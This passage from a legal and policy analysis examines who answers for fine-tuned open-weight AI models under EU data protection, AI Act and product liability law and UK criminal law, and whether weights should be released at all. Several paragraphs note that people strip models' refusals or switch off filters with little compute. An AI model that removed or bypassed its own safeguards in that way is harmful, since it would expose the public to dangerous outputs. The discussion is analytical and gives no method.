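Fine-tuning can also give the firm duties that the developer doesn't have. If the developer used unlearning to suppress Mia's address, the firm's further training might bring it back. The developer's version could then count as anonymous while the firm's does not, so the firm has to test its own model rather than rely on the developer's tests.

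The developer and the firm are probably not jointly responsible for the app. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice held that an online shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its site shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By the same reasoning, the developer is responsible for publishing a file that contains Mia's address, and the firm and the pharmacy are responsible for what they do with it.

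### The one-third rule in the AI Act

The AI Act puts the duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, and the European Commission can ask only a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it).

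For many language models, the guidelines estimate compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The developer's model took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. The firm's 50 million tokens took 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is 100,000 times too few. At the speed the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, the firm's fine-tuning would take one chip about 80 minutes, and reaching the threshold would take it about 15 years.

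Because P is the same on both sides, the rule comes down to comparing token counts, and the firm would become the provider only if it trained on more than 5 trillion tokens. Even the Apertus team used only 4 trillion additional tokens to make version 1.5 of its smaller model, which had originally been trained on 15 trillion. An outsider who had done the same work would not have become the provider.

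If a modifier can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, a fixed threshold applies. For ordinary general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 700 billion tokens for this model. A developer's secrecy therefore makes the threshold for becoming a provider of this model about seven times lower. For models with systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

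The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the one-third compute threshold and calls it forward-looking. But compute is a poor guide to danger. Someone can strip a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute that trained it, and that may change the risk more than training it on trillions of tokens of extra text would. Since the threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could still treat that person as a provider. However, its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and equates those circumstances with meeting the threshold. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

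A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training data summary have to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models.

In the example, the developer remains the only provider of the model. The software firm is the provider of an AI system, the medicines tool, and the pharmacy is a deployer. If the Commission wanted the fine-tuned weights withdrawn under Article 93, it could ask only the developer, which did not make them and can't take them down. National authorities could act against the tool, but there would be no tool if the firm had only uploaded its weights to a hub.

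### What open-source developers are exempt from

A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence need not write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If the developer is based outside the EU, it need not appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

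The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. It does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires very popular services to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences seem not to qualify, because they have such a requirement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

These conditions could also discourage developers from preparing to send corrections. A clause that makes holders switch to the newest version, like the one in Stable Diffusion's licence, restricts use of the old version, so the developer might lose its exemption. However, the Commission accepts proportionate safety terms for uses that pose a significant risk to fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right, so a narrow clause might be allowed.

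Lists of recipients raise the same problem. The Commission treats a developer that collects personal data in return for access like one that charges money, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security. It is unclear whether emailing users that a new version omits someone's address, as the Apertus team could do, counts as using their data for security, though a developer can avoid the question by keeping no list.

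### Who pays when a fine-tuned model injures someone

A customer asks the pharmacy's app about one medicine, gets the dose for the other and ends up in hospital. If all three companies put their products on the market in 2027, she can rely on the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. She must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court must presume whichever she has shown to be likely.

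The directive covers software, including AI systems, but information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The developer could argue that a wrong dose is also information. The customer has a good answer, because the directive treats AI providers as manufacturers and the dose came from running the software. No court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

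The injured person can sue the software firm as the manufacturer of the tool and the model's developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. She can also sue the pharmacy if the app carries its name. Each can be liable for the whole sum, and they can divide it among themselves afterwards. The developer can't use a disclaimer in its licence to defeat her claim.

The directive would help Mia much less. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, and a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. She would need a medically recognised psychological injury.

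### Substantial modification and the manufacturer's control

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk.

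Fine-tuning a general model to advise on medicines changes its purpose and its hazards. Whether the change was unforeseen depends partly on the developer's risk assessment. If the developer listed medical advice as an expected use, it would be harder to shift responsibility to the firm that fine-tuned the model. That firm is a manufacturer anyway because it sells its own tool, so the rule on unforeseen changes matters more to companies that only republish modified weights.

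A modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect is in a part of the product it did not affect. A garage that fits new seats to a car with faulty brakes could use this defence. Fine-tuning can change every parameter, so the modifier of a model may be unable to identify an unaffected part. It could still run the original model and show that the original confuses the same two medicines.

The developer's liability for other people's changes depends on whether those changes were within its control. Under the directive, control includes modifications by third parties that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Read literally, this definition could make the developer liable for defects that strangers introduce, because the Apache 2.0 licence expressly allows anyone to modify the model. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because the examples in the preamble concern closer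 relationships, such as an appliance maker that lets another company supply its updates. The preamble also says that a manufacturer does not consent to added components merely by failing to prohibit them. But an open licence expressly permits changes, so the developer can't be certain that it would avoid liability.

Control also includes the ability to supply updates. Suppose the developer published the model with the correct maximum dose of a medicine, and a regulator lowered the maximum a year later. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arises after release, but it can be liable if the defect is a lack of updates needed for safety and supplying them was within its control. The software firm can update its tool, so it would have little excuse for not doing so. The developer can only upload a corrected file, but the preamble excludes liability where the owner fails to install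 an update. Publishing the correction would therefore protect the developer better than doing nothing. It would not help with the confusion between the two medicines, which was in the weights from the start.

The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Universities that publish a model for research would usually be exempt, and a company that built the model into a product would be solely liable for the model's defects. A company like Google probably can't rely on the exclusion just because Gemma is free, since giving something away can be part of a business. Supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A university that keeps a list of recipients could therefore lose the exclusion too.

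Claims normally expire ten years after the product first came on the market. A substantially modified version gets its own ten years, but the developer's liability for the original can end while people are still using it.

### Models that imitate real people

These rules hardly reach the people who make some of the most harmful fine-tuned models. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford counted almost 35,000 downloadable image models that reproduced the likeness of an identifiable person. Most were on Civitai, a hub for image generators. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the models, 96% depicted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the models' descriptions signalled that they were for making sexual images without consent. Making such a model took as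 few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

The one-third rule does not cover the makers of these fine-tuned versions. The image generator that the Commission uses as an example took 200,000 hours of chip time to train, so a modifier would need to use a third of that, roughly 67,000 hours, to become a provider. Product liability also does little, because the makers are often hobbyists and the harm is usually to privacy and dignity.

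The GDPR fits better, because a model made to imitate someone can't be anonymous and uploading it to a public hub isn't a purely household activity. The woman in the photographs can demand erasure from the model's maker, but she may know only their username. She has no reason to write to the developer of the original image generator, which may never have had a photograph of her.

Removal by a hub is quicker, but it doesn't last. In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, often under names that did not identify the person depicted.

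### Laws against possessing certain models

A criminal law can apply to everyone in a country who holds a model, without anyone having to find them first. Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing", including a file, made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on a particular child's likeness, and some sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found a web page linking to models of 128 named victims.

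In late August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence as prospective, meaning it was not yet in force. It will start only when ministers set a date. Meanwhile, the Internet Watch Foundation found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Unlike the GDPR and the AI Act, Section 72 will apply to Jonas's laptop. He has a defence if he neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was, or if someone sent it to him unasked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A hub is not liable for a user's upload if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. According to the factsheet, the section is not aimed at developers of general image models.

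A second offence, in force since 29 June 2026, covers generators of fake intimate images. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* punishes people who make or supply such tools with up to three years in prison, but not people who only possess them. Using one can still be a crime, because creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult has been an offence since 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026).

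Section 99 could reach a developer more easily than section 72. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that someone makes or supplies the tool for generating such images, and a developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent their creation without consent. For a hosted generator, those steps might include a filter. A court might expect more from a developer that publishes weights, because anyone can then remove the filter. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives police guidance on the offence.

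Possession offences suit files that almost no one has a lawful reason to keep. Parliament could hardly make it a crime to have Llama because the model can output Mia's address, when millions of people have good reasons to keep their copies.

### Should the developer answer for what others build?

The practical case for holding the developer liable is that the victim may have nobody else to sue. The person who fine-tuned the model may be anonymous or have no money, and the derivative may be one of the "models in the dark" whose origins nobody can easily trace. The developer is also the only one who can act before copies spread, for example by filtering its training data, and liability would give it a reason to do so. Developers can also foresee fine-tuning, since they publish weights partly so that people can adapt them.

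The person who fine-tunes a model chooses the data and the purpose, and no developer can supervise 150,000 derivatives. The Commission accepts that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk. If developers were liable for everything built on their models, they might stop publishing weights, and universities might stop first because they have less money for lawsuits. Victims would then lose the ability to test a model without the developer's permission.

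A developer that licenses its model commercially can protect itself by contract. The law firm Orrick's guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and a promise from the modifier to cover any fines it causes. Orrick warns that such terms could be risky for open-source models. The Commission insists that users be free to modify these models, so their developers have to choose between controlling modifications and keeping their exemptions.

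The fairest division would make the developer responsible for faults already in the original model, and the fine-tuner responsible for faults that fine-tuning added. When the weights are published, an expert can often tell which kind a fault is by giving both versions the same questions. For example, if a fine-tuned model confuses two medicines, the developer should share the cost if the original does too. Otherwise, the fine-tuner should bear it.

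Responsibility is harder to assign when someone fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, because the dangerous knowledge came from the developer but someone else chose to make it available. People have done this to thousands of models, so developers can't plausibly call it unforeseeable, and they should judge their models' safety as if the refusals were already gone.

The developer of an image generator has a stronger defence when a stranger fine-tunes it on 20 photographs of a woman who wasn't in the original training data. But the developer could still have left sexual images out of that data, a safeguard that someone with a copy of the weights can't remove by switching off a filter. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, but many users disliked the result and kept using version 1.5, which they already had.

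## Should the loss of recall change whether and how weights are released?

Safeguards built into the training data carry over to every copy of a model, but a fix made after publication reaches only the people who install it. On a strict view, a developer that can't correct or erase someone's data after publication must therefore deal with that data beforehand or not publish. noyb used a version of this argument against Meta's training plans, and the EDPB has taken a similar position on blockchains, which also make deletion very difficult.

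### The argument for acting first

Article 25 of the GDPR requires a controller to build data protection into its processing from the time it chooses its methods. A developer that decides to publish a model's weights knows that it will lose control of the copies, so it can hardly plead that correction is impossible when someone later asks it to remove her address. This argument applies only to models whose weights contain personal data.

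The GDPR does not forbid publishing something that can't be recalled. The duty to inform others under Article 17(2) would be pointless if controllers always had to retrieve every copy. Losing the ability to recall a model therefore doesn't make its release unlawful by itself. But the developer should consider that loss when weighing its interests against other people's, because a harm that nobody can undo is worse than one that lasts until the next update.

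Whether to release weights depends on what they contain. The insurer's model in the CNIL's example, which reveals a claimant's settlement, should stay on the insurer's servers. Releasing a general model that can recite ministers' birthplaces is much easier to justify.

### What the EDPB decided about blockchains

A blockchain, such as Bitcoin's, is a shared record that many computers, called nodes, each hold in full. Each new block of entries has a cryptographic link to the one before, so the other nodes can detect any change to an old entry. The EDPB published draft advice on putting personal data in such records in April 2025 and adopted the final version, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), on 7 July 2026.

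Deleting an entry from a blockchain resembles recalling published weights. Every node would have to change or delete its copy, and the original might still survive somewhere. The EDPB nevertheless says that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked" to justify breaking the GDPR, repeating a phrase from its 2024 report on ChatGPT.

Controllers must therefore plan for erasure, objection and correction before they record anything. The EDPB advises them to keep personal data off the blockchain and record only a proof that the data exist. If the controller then deletes the data it holds elsewhere in response to an erasure request, what remains on the chain should no longer identify anyone. The EDPB prefers blockchains where an authority decides who may take part, and accepts public ones only if the purpose requires public access. If these measures are not enough, it tells controllers to consider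 another technology.

Applied to AI, this approach would favour hosting a model, or supplying its weights under contract to known customers, unless the developer's purpose required publication. It would also favour keeping facts about individuals in a separate database that the model consults and the developer can correct. A company building a customer service tool could easily do this. The developer of a general model could do so only partly, because it does not choose what its model memorises, whereas a blockchain's users decide what to record.

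Correction is easier on a blockchain than in published model weights. The EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling a false one can sometimes be enough, since anyone reading the chain can see both. Someone running an old copy of a model does not see the new version.

The guidelines also cast doubt on the hash filter that the Apertus team first promised. The EDPB considers plain hashes generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain and recommends adding a secret key or a long random value. A filter that every holder runs can't keep that key or value secret, because each holder's software needs it to check the model's answers.

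Blockchain supporters objected to the draft guidelines. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani complained that the draft ignored how the technology works because it could require someone to delete an entire blockchain. The *Statement on EDPB Guidelines 02/2025*, also a reply to the consultation, objected that the draft assumed a hierarchy that public blockchains lack. Under the final text, a controller that did not plan for deletion may still have to delete the whole chain. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) dismissed the claim that it was banning public blockchains, calling it a general opinion unrelated to the substance.

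The EDPB's guidelines do not ban public blockchains, but they allow personal data on them only in limited cases. A similar rule for AI would restrict what a published model may contain without prohibiting publication. The EDPB has not adopted such a rule, and its guidelines do not bind the courts on blockchains or AI.

### The case for publishing anyway

Hosted models also fail at erasure. OpenAI said it could not correct the date of birth in noyb's earlier case, and outsiders can't inspect what remains in a hosted model's weights, so hosting may not satisfy the law either. But a filter on a popular chatbot still protects the person concerned from most of its users, and open-weight developers can't offer that protection.

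Publishing a model's weights helps outsiders find its faults but makes those faults harder to remedy. Most of the experiments that have shown what models memorise used open-weight models. In July 2026 a group of technology companies argued in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. But when someone finds that a published model has memorised a person's address, the discovery also shows everyone with an old copy where to look.

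Holders can repair their own copies without waiting for the developer. A hospital can also protect patients' privacy by running a downloaded model on its own computers instead of sending their records to another company. But the risk falls on people whose data were in the training set, and neither they nor the patients chose this arrangement.

A ban on publishing weights in one country would also leave foreign models and existing copies in circulation. Many developers train on overlapping collections of web pages, so a page with Mia's address may have gone into several models. A national ban therefore can't be expected to achieve much, but developers still have good reason to take precautions, since each model that omits her address is one fewer that can reveal it.

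### Staged release since GPT-2

Staged release means widening access to a model in steps, publishing the weights last or never. OpenAI made the practice well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. It feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own replica.

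Those nine months did not reveal what the model had memorised about people. In December 2020, thirteen months after full publication, a team led by Nicholas Carlini of Google showed that GPT-2 could reproduce parts of its training data. They generated hundreds of thousands of texts, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed with OpenAI's help that 604 of them were. Sixteen contained private individuals' contact details, which OpenAI could no longer withdraw from anyone who had the weights.

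In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted them as a torrent. Even a limited release can become full publication once outsiders have the weights, so a developer that wants to be able to reverse a trial has to keep the weights on its own servers.

Developers now differ widely in whether they host a model before publishing its weights. DeepSeek published R1's weights the same day it made the model available in its chatbot. xAI offered Grok 2 as a hosted model for a year before publishing it. OpenAI did not offer gpt-oss to the public before publishing it in August 2025, but tested it by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Such tests are valuable because they imitate what holders of the weights will do. But these tests were about dangerous capabilities, and a model that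 can output Mia's address could still pass them.

### What a hosted trial would reveal

To test for rights problems, a developer could host the model for a few months, invite people to ask it about themselves, and publish the weights only after correcting what they found. It could handle many requests in one retraining. Outsiders would not have the old weights to compare with the new ones, so the correction would reveal far less about who had complained.

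The trial would probably find false claims about famous people, because many users ask about them, though even this is uncertain. Google published Gemma 3 more than seven months before Marsha Blackburn complained about it, so a three-month trial could easily have missed the accusation against her.

A trial would protect private individuals less well. Suppose a model gives Mia's address in one answer out of 1,000 when someone asks where she lives, and five people ask during the trial. The chance that any of them sees the address is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Her former partner could ask a downloaded copy 3,000 times, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Some compressed models produce 44 tokens a second on a laptop, and at that speed 3,000 answers of 50 tokens take less than an hour. He would still have to tell the true address from any invented ones. The developer could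 run the same test before release if Mia had asked it to.

A trial on a hosted service can also miss false claims that the model would make on its own. If the developer connects the model to a search engine, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT before noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, or filters its output, users may never see those claims. The developer should therefore let testers use the model without search or filters.

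Some problems appear only when people have the weights. Fine-tuning can bring back data that the developer suppressed, compression can change a model's answers, and a hobbyist can train an image model to imitate someone who was never in the original data. The developer can test for the first two itself, but testing can't rule out the third.

The last version tested in a trial should also be the exact file that the developer plans to publish. Otherwise a late change could expose someone who had found no problem during the trial, as happens to Bob in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*. Repeating the trial after each change would catch some of these cases, but it would delay publication, and an open-weight model loses much of its value once newer ones overtake it. Developers might accept a delay of a few months for a model trained on customers' records, but few would accept a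 year for a general one.

### Removing data before training

Someone's data is easiest to deal with before training, when the developer can delete a page without changing a model. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) recommend that developers use filters that recognise phone numbers and similar formats, leave out sites used mainly by children, and exclude publications that could expose someone to abuse or physical harm.

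A format filter would catch a phone number but not a sentence saying that Mia lives above the bakery. Excluding the local club's page would work better, but usually only Mia, not the developer, knows that the page is dangerous.

The EDPB also mentions deduplication, which means removing repeated copies of the same text. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that language models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Deduplication costs little, and developers often do it anyway because it improves their models. But it doesn't help when different pages give the same address in different words.

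### Training that limits memorisation

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much any one piece of text can change the parameters and adds random noise. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one piece of text and any set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A is the training procedure. A small ε means that including the text hardly changes which model comes out, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

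Google used this method to train VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion parameters published in September 2025. The guarantee protects each piece of training text 1,024 tokens long, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in ten billion. Apart from the small exception that δ allows, including any one piece could make any outcome at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Google detected no word-for-word memorisation when it gave the model the openings of training passages.

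This protection suits published weights because holders can't remove it, whereas they can remove an output filter. Fine-tuning or compressing the file can't reveal more about the original training data than the file already contains, unless the holder adds some of those data again.

Differential privacy lowers a model's quality. Google judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, and adding noise also requires much more computation. The guarantee weakens when a fact appears in several places. If five passages give Mia's address, the factor rises from e² to e¹⁰, about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Differential privacy also does not stop a model from falsely claiming that someone committed a crime.

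Developers of general models are therefore unlikely to adopt it soon, though it could suit a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' conversations. The company can then add the noise only during fine-tuning, so the model keeps most of what it learned from public text.

### Time to object before training

The EDPB suggests letting people object before a developer collects their data, without having to give the reasons that Article 21 requires. It also suggests that developers keep an opt-out list of people's accounts on particular sites. The CNIL has similarly suggested that developers leave a "reasonable period" between telling people that a data set contains their data and starting to train (Kristensen, Yildiz and Shen, 2024, *French data protection authority launches new public consultation*).

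An objection period suits open-weight models particularly well, because an objection that arrives before training protects the person from every future holder of the weights. But people have to be told about it, which can be difficult. Meta could notify its own users, but a developer that collects pages from the whole web has no contact with most of the people mentioned in them. The EDPB accepts that informing each of them may be impossible, in which case it requires a public notice. Privacy World (2026), a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, remarks that almost nobody reads such notices.

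The objection period would mainly help people who already know they are at risk. For instance, a shelter for victims of domestic violence could tell its residents how to object, and one central list would spare them from writing to every developer. The list would be dangerous if it leaked, so its operator would have to guard it carefully.

### The CNIL's draft conditions for open publication

In July 2024 the French regulator, the CNIL, proposed in *The legal basis of legitimate interests* (2024) that the benefits of openness should count in favour of a developer relying on legitimate interest, provided the developer takes measures to limit the harm. Those benefits include letting other researchers check a model. It said that publishing documentation and code can help too, but that publishing the training data may itself put people at risk.

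According to Kristensen and colleagues, the measures were sufficient transparency, legal limits on reuse such as restrictive licences, technical security, and arrangements that let people learn about the processing and exercise their rights. The last is the hardest to meet, because a developer can't make holders of the weights adopt a new version.

A developer that uses a restrictive licence could also lose its open-source exemptions under the AI Act, although a narrow clause, such as a ban on extracting personal data, might satisfy both the CNIL and the European Commission. Such a clause would not stop Mia's former partner, but it would give a hub a clear reason to remove a derivative built to extract such data.

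The CNIL did not finalise these conditions with its other advice on legitimate interest in June 2025. It said in its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) that it would later respond to comments on the open-source sheet with a new sheet based on a use case. The 2024 text therefore shows how the regulator was thinking but is not settled advice. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) also describes PANAME, a partnership for auditing how well AI models keep data confidential, which could give developers a standard test to run before publication.

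The EDPB's newer draft on web scraping does not discuss publishing weights. In its example of a text model that would generally pass the balancing test, the developer uses only freely accessible text that people clearly made public themselves, limits memorisation, helps people to exercise their rights and restricts harmful output "through technical or contractual measures". Anyone who holds the weights can switch off a filter or ignore a contract, so a developer that published the same model would lose much of the protection the example relies on.

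Privacy World argues that filters should not count in the balance even for hosted models, because the data remain in the weights. This is right about published weights but goes too far for hosted models, where a good filter reduces the chance that anyone sees the data. Privacy World also objects that the EDPB, like the Cologne court, takes some of its leniency on sensitive data from the law on search engines, which can undo the harm to one person on request.

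### The American debate of 2026

The United States debated open-weight models in the summer of 2026 for reasons other than the loss of recall. Chinese developers were publishing strong models such as Kimi K3, and Tom's Hardware reported that the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the government about the risks of such models, according to Fortune (2026).

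On 24 July, 25 companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published the letter on open weights. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only major American AI developer that had not. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while supporting limits that would remove what makes open-weight models useful.

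Microsoft and the other signatories of the letter concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that cybersecurity defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. The signatories do not mention correction, erasure or the people in the training data, although they say that open weights let organisations control their own data, meaning the companies that use the models.

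Microsoft's own experience with VibeVoice less than a year earlier counts against waiting for harm to be demonstrated, because withdrawing it did not remove the copies that people had already made.

Proposals to license the release of weights raise a free-speech question under the US Constitution. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish encryption software on the internet. A federal appeals court held in *Bernstein* in 1999 that this was an unlawful restraint on speech, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never reheard it. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech. Weights differ from source code, however, in that nobody reads billions of parameters to understand another person's ideas, as programmers do with code.

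Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that what an AI model writes is speech, but this does not settle whether the model's weights are speech too. Vagle recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. American courts generally expect a licensing system for speech to have clear criteria, quick decisions and access to a judge. A rule that required developers to test for memorised addresses before publishing weights could meet those conditions more easily than one that let officials decide which models were too dangerous.

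Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. That doubt applies less to a duty to prepare a model before release, because the developer still has the only copy. European regulators are better placed to impose such a duty, since their law already gives individuals rights over their data. When the EDPB finalises its web scraping guidelines, it could begin by stating whether its example of a lawful text model would still pass the test if the developer published the weights.
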